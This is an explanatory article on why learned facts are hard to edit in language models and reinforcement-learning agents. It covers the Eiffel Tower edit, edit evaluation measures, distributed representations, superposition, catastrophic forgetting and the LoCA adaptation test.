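# Editing learned facts in neural networks, and why it is hard

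## What is a fact in a trained network, and what would editing it mean?

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained neural network treats as true on a chosen point, without retraining it from scratch. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program performs its task well. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn to predict text. They pick up facts in the process, because a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris predicts the text of guidebooks better than one that does not. In the best-known edit, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made one small change inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion adjustable numbers, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given a prompt about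 getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model described a train journey to Rome.

People want to edit facts for several practical reasons. Some facts go out of date. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) mentions the marathon world record. A model may still credit it to Eliud Kipchoge, whose record was broken in 2023. Models also absorb errors and social biases from their training text, and they sometimes memorize private details about people. A developer may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Some safety researchers go further and want to control what a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) has this motivation and studies how firmly a model believes a false fact that researchers have implanted in it.

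### A database has a row for the fact

A database stores a fact in a specific location. A table of landmarks, for example, has a row for the Eiffel Tower and a column for the city, and one command changes "Paris" to "Rome" in that cell. Every later query that reads the cell returns "Rome", and no other cell changes.

A trained network has no such row. It stores what it has learned about the tower in the same numbers that hold its French grammar and its knowledge of the Louvre. Zhu and colleagues write that each fact is spread over many of the network's numbers, and that each number can affect many facts. Facts are spread this way because of how training works and how much a network has to store. Zhu and colleagues define the goal of an edit in terms of sets. If the model holds a collection of facts F, and someone wants to replace a subset S with new facts M, the edited model should hold everything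 in F except S, plus M. This describes the actual operation in a database, but only the desired result in a network.

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix (a grid of numbers) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The entries of the matrices are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations, and they differ with every input. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, reports the use of "long-term memory" for weights and "short-term memory" for activations. Typing "the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome" into a chat window changes the activations for that conversation but not the weights, so the network will place the tower in Paris again in the next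 conversation.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The weights start out random. At each step the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave "Paris" 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3; at 90 percent it is about 0.1. Calculus then yields the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The procedure moves every weight a small step the other way:

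w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Applying this rule repeatedly over an enormous amount of text produces a model that can give the location of the Eiffel Tower. The rule doesn't specify where in the network to store that fact; it changes any weight whose change lowers the loss.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from already trained weights, usually on a much smaller set of texts. An obvious way to try to edit a fact is to fine-tune on sentences that put the tower in Rome. Zhu and colleagues tried the equivalent on small early models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. When they fine-tuned on the changed facts alone, with no limit on how far the weights could move, the models learned the new facts well, but their accuracy on all the other facts fell almost to zero. They regard correcting the training text and training again as the natural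 and reliable alternative, but think it impractical for a handful of facts. Someone would have to find every passage that implies the old fact and then pay for the training.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has a few hundred entries in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through the layers. What matters for editing is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and they treat it as a channel through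 which all the layers communicate. In symbols, for the token at position i and the layer numbered l:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The vector after the layer, h(i, l), is the vector before it plus a, the output of attention, and m, the output of the feed-forward part. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how strongly to draw on each of the others, then copies a mixture of their contents into that token's vector. In GPT-style models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the vector at "Tower" can include information from "Eiffel", but it cannot reflect that the sentence is about location, because those words come later.

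The feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one token's vector at a time. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

MLP(z) = W_proj · σ(W_fc · z)

The first matrix, W_fc, expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function σ suppresses most of the negative entries. The second matrix, W_proj, turns what is left into the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Several of the most widely used editing methods change W_proj, on the hypothesis that this pair of matrices works as a kind of memory, in which the pattern for a subject retrieves facts about that subject.

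After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, so the prediction "Paris" results from a long sum with contributions from many matrices.

### Black boxes and world models

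People often call such a network a black box because nobody can look down a list of 6 billion numbers and tell what the model will answer about the Eiffel Tower, or which numbers to change so that it answers differently. This is true even of open models, whose weights anyone can download and print. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a network from its weights to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In 2021 they were working on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they thought fully reverse engineering large models was still very far off.

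Researchers can now see much more of what happens inside a network than they could in 2021. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which still uses the Eiffel Tower as its running example, lists the internal features (recurring patterns of activation with a recognizable topic) that differ when the fact changes from Paris to Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appear, and features for French history disappear. However, a list of active features describes what happens on a given prompt and does not by itself identify which weights to rewrite.

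A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how the world is or will be. Some agents have a separate world model, a network that predicts the next situation from the current one and a proposed action. A language model's world model is usually implicit in its weights, and shows only when the model completes sentences about Paris, or about trains from Berlin, more or less accurately. A separate world model is easier to identify, but it is also a network, and it too has no database row for the fact that someone wants to correct.

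### In what sense a model believes something

The philosopher David Chalmers, as The Decoder reports, counts the world models of AI systems as their beliefs and their goal states as their desires. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because the model's basic function is to produce likely continuations of text. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected readers' interpretation of this as a claim that models are "really" nothing but text predictors. His concern was with how people use words, and he regards the concept of belief as tied to behavior, so the word may fit some systems better than others.

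Chalmers avoids much of the dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by using the term "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior makes sense on the supposition that it believes something, whether or not there is a mind behind the behavior. Work on editing needs only roughly this sense of belief, in which a model believes a proposition if it answers, reasons and acts as if the proposition were true. Believing something in this sense implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

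Even in this modest sense, having a belief takes more than giving one right answer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), which helped bring the word into the editing literature, says that an entity with beliefs should be sensitive to new information and show some logical consistency. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model's output depends on it. An edit can easily fall short of these standards. The online investigation *But is it really in Rome?* repeated the Eiffel Tower edit and found that the edited model placed the tower in Rome or Paris depending on the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to say what the model believes about the tower.

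Whether "belief" is a useful word for a given model is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to test it. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player hides a secret role, and social science experiments with outcomes to forecast. For every case they gave the model 16 different instructions. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, drives all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed relation is

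logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the language model acts as though it holds one belief about the case, an observer should be able to infer z from its stated probabilities and then predict its decisions.

For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of their variance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. This supports describing strong models as having beliefs. However, the unknowns were new cases described in the prompt, so the experiment tested judgments the model forms on the spot, not whether facts stored in the weights behave as coherently. Most editing experiments also use open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are probably nearer the weak end of the range,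 where "belief" is a less accurate description.

### What an edit has to achieve

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To find out whether a model has the fact, they turn s and r into a prompt and check whether the model continues with o. An edit replaces the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

with o* = Rome. The falsehood is deliberate. If a model answers "Rome" after the edit, it cannot have known the answer beforehand. The dataset that Meng and colleagues built for such tests, CounterFact, contains 21,919 counterfactual statements of this sort.

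Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give the standard formal statement of the goal. The edited model should produce the new answer for inputs within the scope of the edit and do exactly what the old model did for every input x outside it, so that f_edited(x) = f(x). Reliability, generalization and locality, each scored as a share of test prompts, measure how nearly an edit meets this standard. Yao and colleagues added a fourth such measure, portability, because paraphrases often change only a few words and are a weak test of whether a model can handle the implications of an edit. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, still use these four measures and complain that many studies leave out portability.

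| Measure | What it counts | Test from the Eiffel Tower edit | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Edited prompts that now get the new answer | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of … | Rome |
| Generalization | Rephrased prompts that get the new answer | Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality | Unrelated prompts whose answers stay as they were | The Louvre Museum is located in the city of … | Paris |
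| Portability | Questions that depend on the new fact by inference and get a correct answer | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |

An edited model can score high on one measure and very low on another. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on CounterFact edits, reliability was 99.9 percent and generalization was 97.5 percent, but locality was 1 percent. The model had learned the new answers but lost almost all of the old ones on the neighboring prompts. Locality measures whether the edited model's answers match the original model's, regardless of whether they are true. If the original model placed the Louvre in Lyon, an edited model that still placed it there would pass.

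Generalization and portability overlap in practice. Meng and colleagues count "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" as a paraphrase, although completing it correctly also requires knowing that visitors fly to the city where a landmark is located. Scores from different test sets are therefore not strictly comparable. Yao and colleagues test portability with three kinds of question. The first refers to the subject by another name, such as "the Iron Lady" for the tower. The second reverses the relation, as in "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" The third requires one further step of inference, as the question about the country does. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives a more practical example of the third kind: after an edit to who is President of the United States, the model should also give the new President's party.

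All four measures require someone to decide beforehand what lies within the scope of the edit, which is less clear than the formula suggests. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) rates whole passages written by edited models, partly on whether they remain consistent with the old facts. The year the tower was completed should not change, and the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, should stay in Paris. But one of the paper's worked examples also lists "The Eiffel Tower is located in France" as an old fact, and gives the lowest consistency rating to a passage that puts the tower in Italy. Anyone who accepted that the tower is in Rome would have to accept that it is in Italy. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) also does not specify what they should conclude about the Paris World's Fair of 1889, for which Eiffel's company built the tower. That is a question about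 how to revise beliefs rationally.

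## Why is learned knowledge spread over shared weights?

Even when it is clear which answers an edit should change, the weights that produce those answers also produce others that should stay the same. Nobody designs a network this way; it follows from the training rule. The loss that gradient descent lowers is a total over all the training text, so the gradient for a single weight is a total too:

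∂L/∂w = ∂L₁/∂w + ∂L₂/∂w + ∂L₃/∂w + …

with one term for each training example. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower pushes the weight one way, a sentence with a French verb may push it the other way, and the weight moves by the sum. It ends up at a value that suits the whole collection reasonably well. No term in the sum rewards the network for keeping the tower's location in weights of its own. The random starting weights don't favor a tidy layout either, since the tower's name sends signals through nearly all of them from the first step.

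Gradient descent adjusts weights to lower the loss, and sharing weights among facts usually lowers it more than storing each fact in its own weights, because shared weights help a network generalize and store more.

### Patterns instead of places

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic account. In the simplest scheme, a local representation, one unit (a neuron, or one entry in a layer's activations) stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. When a pattern is not active, the network keeps only the weights that can re-create it. Each weight helps to re-create many patterns, so no single place in the network holds a particular pattern.

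Suppose such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights through which the chimpanzee pattern acts. The gorilla pattern overlaps with it, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections mainly change the effect of the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the network comes to associate liking onions with the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. In a local scheme, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections would not affect predictions about gorillas, and the designer would have to add a separate mechanism for generalizing.

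Hinton and colleagues call the same transfer "interference" when the task is to remember unrelated items accurately. They expected it to be mild if training changes a very large number of weights very slightly, because the small changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. Using perpendicular patterns would remove both the interference and the generalization.

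Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each involved in many words. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than deleting one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers also added noise to the weights, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network on most of the words. The omitted words recovered substantially too, because retraining repaired weights that all the words used. Damaging shared weights is therefore a poor way to delete one item, and retraining on other items may restore it.

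### Two facts in one row of weights

A matrix with a single row is enough to calculate interference exactly. Call the vector that enters the matrix a key, and the number that comes out the value stored under that key. The row is w = (2, 1), and the two keys are k1 = (1, 0) and k2 = (0.6, 0.8). The output is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

w · k1 = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2

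w · k2 = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

Someone now wants the output for k1 to be 5. If the loss is the squared error on k1, its gradient is a multiple of k1 itself, so gradient descent moves the row along k1 until it has added 3 · k1 = (3, 0). The new row is (5, 1). The output for k1 is 5, as intended, but the output for k2 has risen from 2 to 3.8. The unwanted rise is

3 × (k1 · k2) = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8

The dot product k1 · k2 measures how much the keys overlap. If the second key were (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the overlap would be zero and the second key's output would not change.

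Adding (3, −2.25) to the original row instead raises the output for k1 by 3 and leaves the output for k2 at 2. But the editor has to know k2 to find this change, which is larger than the first one and would also lower the output for a third key, (0, 1), by 2.25. A change to a row with d entries can protect at most d − 1 other keys that point in independent directions, so a row with two entries can protect only one. Some editing methods compute changes like this for real models, which have thousands of entries per row but also a great many keys.

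### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, looked for a stored proposition in a complete trained network. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with about 70 adjustable numbers. They coded 16 short propositions as strings of zeros and ones. The network learned to give an output above 0.9 for the ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for the six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It also generalized to propositions that were not in its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

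They then trained a second network in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, whereas adding the proposition to a database would add only one row. No separable part of the second network represented the new proposition.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn identical material. Some of the differences may therefore not come from learning about fish eggs. But the argument doesn't need the second network, because in the first one every answer already depends on many weights and every weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition about dogs and fur played a part in a particular answer.

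Ramsey and colleagues were challenging the ordinary idea of belief. People normally assume that someone can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else, and that when Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, there is a fact about which of his beliefs led him to that conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like the small network, it contains nothing that fits this idea, and beliefs may turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies that this does not follow, since quantum physics does not support the everyday picture of medium-sized objects either, yet tables and chairs exist. Explaining why editing is hard does not require settling this dispute, only the narrower claim that no separable part of the weights encodes a single proposition.

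### Reading a fact and rewriting it

Critics of that claim argued that the activations might encode each proposition separately. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activations are too brief to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network shows a given pattern only while it processes the matching input. Other critics then proposed that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The reply was that the dispositions for different propositions cannot be separated, since the same weights underlie all of them.

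Ramsey and colleagues conceded that somebody might discover a hidden code that keeps propositions separate. A word processor, for example, can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still delete it cleanly. But they thought critics had to show that networks contain anything similar.

Both sides have a point, because reading a fact and rewriting it are different tasks. Someone who records the four hidden values can tell which proposition the network is processing, so in that sense the structure can be read. Rewriting a fact requires changing weights so that the network responds differently the next time. Suppose an editor wants the network to classify "Dogs have fur" as false, and changes only the four weights that lead from the hidden units to the output. Those weights form a row, and the hidden pattern is a key. Hidden values in this type of network are never negative, so any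 two patterns overlap. Subtracting a multiple of the pattern for "Dogs have fur" from the row therefore lowers the output for every other proposition too, especially those whose patterns overlap with it most. The network's answers to a few of them may stay the same because their outputs had room to fall.

Four hidden units leave very little space, and a large language model has far more. There is also evidence that some facts depend more on certain layers than on others. Still, a single layer contains millions of weights, which are also used for other facts.

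### More features than dimensions

Edits would not interfere if every fact had a key perpendicular to all the others. But a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model has to distinguish far more names, topics and contexts than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person. Storing more features than dimensions, as overlapping directions, is called superposition.

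Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when this happens. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

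ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so a feature that is active alone makes each of its neighbors look about a third active. The other two features overlap with it by −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero, and a slightly negative offset helps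 to remove the smaller positive errors.

The trade-off is visible in the loss of a simpler network without ReLU, which has roughly this form:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second contains the dot product from the two-key example, and it rises when directions overlap. In this simpler network, storing more than m features never lowers the loss. With ReLU, negative overlaps are harmless whenever only one feature is active. At 90 percent sparsity, two given features are active together in only 1 percent of inputs. Gradient descent then produces a network that represents extra features but makes occasional errors.

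Real networks show signs of the same thing. *Polysemantic* neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, pieces of program code and people's names, and explains such neurons by superposition. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks. Large models may be easier to edit in one respect, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so any two features may overlap very little. These small overlaps can still add up over a large number of stored associations.

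The toy networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together and opposite directions to features that never do. If language models do something similar, an edit could disturb subjects that rarely appear in the same text as the edited one, where few testers would look. The ape example suggests damage to similar subjects instead. Both kinds of damage can happen in the same model, and test prompts unrelated to the edit would miss some of it if they all came from one narrow source.

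Superposition has limits when a network must compute with features as well as represent them. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. Ignoring constants, a million outputs would need a few thousand neurons but more than ten million weights. So many outputs can share one neuron, but the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of outputs.

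### How much a weight can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many weights factual knowledge takes up. They invented between 10,000 and 10 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts out as short biographies. Then they trained GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million weights only on these biographies. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how much information a model must hold to answer as accurately as it did. A birth city drawn from a list of 200 contains 7.6 bits, and the facts about one person, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits.

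Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. Depth and width made little difference. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the knowledge must be stored very compactly across all the layers. Models without MLP layers also reached 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 exposures their capacity was lower by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention weights can evidently store facts too, although this does not establish how facts are distributed between attention and MLP layers in a model that has both.

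Junk text competes with useful facts for the same weights. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, with each fact seen 100 times in training. Adding a special token before every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Later estimates are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per weight from Morris and colleagues (2025) and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorize all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, in 100 passes over the data.

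This doesn't prove that facts share weights, since a table that stored each fact separately could also hold 2 bits per number. But it does show how much capacity a network would waste by giving each fact its own neuron, the most convenient arrangement for an editor. In an MLP that works on vectors with 4,000 entries, each neuron has 4,000 incoming and 4,000 outgoing weights. At 2 bits each, those weights could hold 16,000 bits, or the details of about 340 of the invented people. A neuron reserved for one person's birth city would use only 7.6 of those bits. A model that has to fit a large part of the internet into its weights doesn't have room for many such neurons.

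### Learning one thing after another

Sharing does little harm while all the facts stay in the training data, because any error that one fact causes in another adds to the loss, and later steps reduce it. The harm starts when training continues on new material alone. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 by training a network on the "ones" addition facts, sums such as 1 + 4, and then on the "twos". The network lost the ones as it learned the twos. This effect is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes a second experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, closer in design to a classic study of human memory, in which the network again forgot abruptly, whereas people would be expected to forget gradually. Ratcliff found that new learning could wipe out well-learned material in networks of several sizes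 and types. Three decades later, Zhu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they fine-tuned BERT on changed facts alone.

The two-key example shows why. After the edit, the row is (5, 1) and gives 3.8 for k2 instead of 2. Training on k2 alone corrects this by subtracting 1.8 · k2, which makes the row (3.92, −0.44). The output for k2 is 2 again, but the output for k1 has dropped from 5 to 3.92. The loss in this step included only the error on k2, so nothing kept the output for k1 at 5. If training keeps alternating between the two keys, the remaining error shrinks to 36 percent with each pass through both keys, and the row approaches (5, −1.25), which gives the correct output for both.

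So weights that satisfy both demands exist, and gradient descent finds them as long as training keeps including examples of both. For a developer changing one fact in a language model by further training, the equivalent would be to mix in examples of everything else the model should retain.

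## Why is it hard to correct what a reinforcement-learning agent has learned?

A language model learns from text, which states many facts outright. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program learning a video game with only the score as feedback, learns by acting. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that is often zero. The agent gets no explanation of why it received a reward, and it can learn to play well without storing the facts that make its moves good. Someone who wants to correct one of those facts may therefore find nothing in the agent that corresponds to it.

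The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. Its value function estimates how much reward it will collect from a given state onward. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The value of a state s is therefore the average, over everything that might happen next, of

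V(s) = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on.

In model-based learning, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward for each action, and it plans by using the model to find the actions that lead to the most reward. In model-free learning, the agent learns a policy, a value function or both from experience, without such a model.

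### A corridor with five states

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of five states, one at a time, starting in state 1. It gets a reward of 1 when it leaves state 5. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. State 5 then has a value of 1, state 4 has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, state 3 has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on back to state 1, which has a value of about 0.656.

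A common model-free method, one-step temporal-difference learning, corrects the value of a state just after the agent has left it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state the agent reached, and α scales the correction. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had predicted.

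Now suppose that the reward at the end drops to 0 and that α is 1, so each new estimate completely replaces the old one. On its first trip after the change, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, which still has the value 0.729. The new estimate for state 1 is 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, which is the value it already had. The other values also stay the same, except that of the last state, which drops to 0. On the second trip, state 4 leads to a state that is now worth 0, so the value of state 4 changes too.

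| Trips since the change | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of the start state, state 1, changes only on the fifth trip. If state 1 also had a side door with a reward of 0.5, the agent would walk to the empty end of the corridor five times before it began to use the door. With a more realistic α of 0.1, the value of state 1 still first changes on the fifth trip, but by less than 0.00001.

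An agent with an explicit model has a table listing the next state and reward for each state. The correction changes one entry, the reward for leaving state 5, from 1 to 0. The agent then recomputes the values backward from the end, gets 0 for all of them, and takes the side door without making any trips first.

The model-free agent has no such entry because it stores only the consequences of the facts. The number 0.656 depends on the length of the corridor, the reward at the end and the discount, but these three can't be recovered from it. A reward of 0.656 for leaving state 1, for example, would have produced the same number. An editor could overwrite all five values by hand, but calculating the new ones requires the model that the agent lacks. A policy retains even less information about the facts, since it may contain only the instruction to go forward.

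Some model-free methods are faster. Sarsa(λ), for example, spreads each prediction error back over the states the agent has just visited, so one trip can be enough to change the start state's value, but a trip that begins near the end of the corridor still doesn't change it. If a neural network computes the values, a correction at state 5 also changes the values of states that the network represents similarly, whether or not they lead to state 5.

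### A test that requires a model

The corridor example suggests that giving the agent a world model would be an easy solution. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to check whether this works. The test draws on neuroscience experiments that distinguish habit from planning in people and rodents. Its environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it.

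| Phase | Where the agent starts its training episodes | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Best destination from most places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everywhere | 4 | 2 | T1 |
| 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 | 1 | 2 | T2 |
| 3 | Everywhere | 1 | 2 | T2 |

The agent is not told that the reward has changed. In phase 2 it can learn that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it cannot visit any place where this should change its behavior. Propagating prediction errors back along a path doesn't help, because every path in phase 2 lies inside the zone. To head for T2 from the middle of the environment, the agent has to combine the new fact about T1 with what it learned earlier about the rest of the environment. This resembles the standard for editing a language model. The agent's prediction for T2 should stay at 2, as locality requires, and its choices elsewhere should reflect the new reward, as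 portability requires.

In the original version, van Seijen and colleagues scored the agent in phase 3. They paused training at intervals, started the agent about halfway between the end points and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The score, called LoCA regret, adds up the training steps between checks, weighted by the failure rate, 1 − f. It measures how much retraining the agent needed, so an agent that had already adapted in phase 2 scores 0.

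In a small grid world, an agent that kept its model in a table and recomputed all its values at every step scored 0 (lower is better). It still scored 0 when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth, or added an irrelevant variable that made the environment five times larger. Two model-free methods, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500. So the test distinguishes agents that have a good model and plan thoroughly, even if they learned the model slowly, from agents without a good model.

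Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a 2019 program that plans with a learned neural model and had set records on Atari games. They used another programmer's implementation and a modified version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. With its best settings, MuZero scored 2,240, against 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). MuZero did better but clearly failed to reach 0, on a task far simpler than the Atari games. PlaNet, a program that learns a world model from images, could not solve this version of Mountain Car, so it received no score. This is probably because the cart needs 80 to 120 steps to reach an end point, while the comparable tasks that PlaNet had solved took 10 to 15.

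Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected to part of this scoring. Once the agent can explore everywhere again, better exploration or a better internal representation will also speed up its retraining, with or without a model. On this view, the gap between 2,240 and 7,300 is weak evidence about MuZero's model, and only the failure to reach 0 should count. Their revised test measures average reward during phase 2, from starting points all over the environment. An agent passes only if it comes close to the best possible result.

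They applied it to PlaNet and its successor DreamerV2 in a task called Reacher, where the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and steers a two-part arm toward a target. Both programs did well in phase 1 but failed to adapt in phase 2.

### Stale data, forgetting and other causes

Some causes lie in how an agent plans, and they occur even when its model is a table. Wan and colleagues compared three table-based agents in the grid world. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one adapted in phase 2. At each step, that agent used a model that predicted one step ahead to update the value of a randomly chosen state, so the new reward gradually affected values everywhere.

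The second agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in. During phase 2 it was always inside the zone, so the values of states outside it stayed out of date even though the model was correct. MuZero also updates its value function only for states it has visited, and Wan and colleagues think this partly explains its failure.

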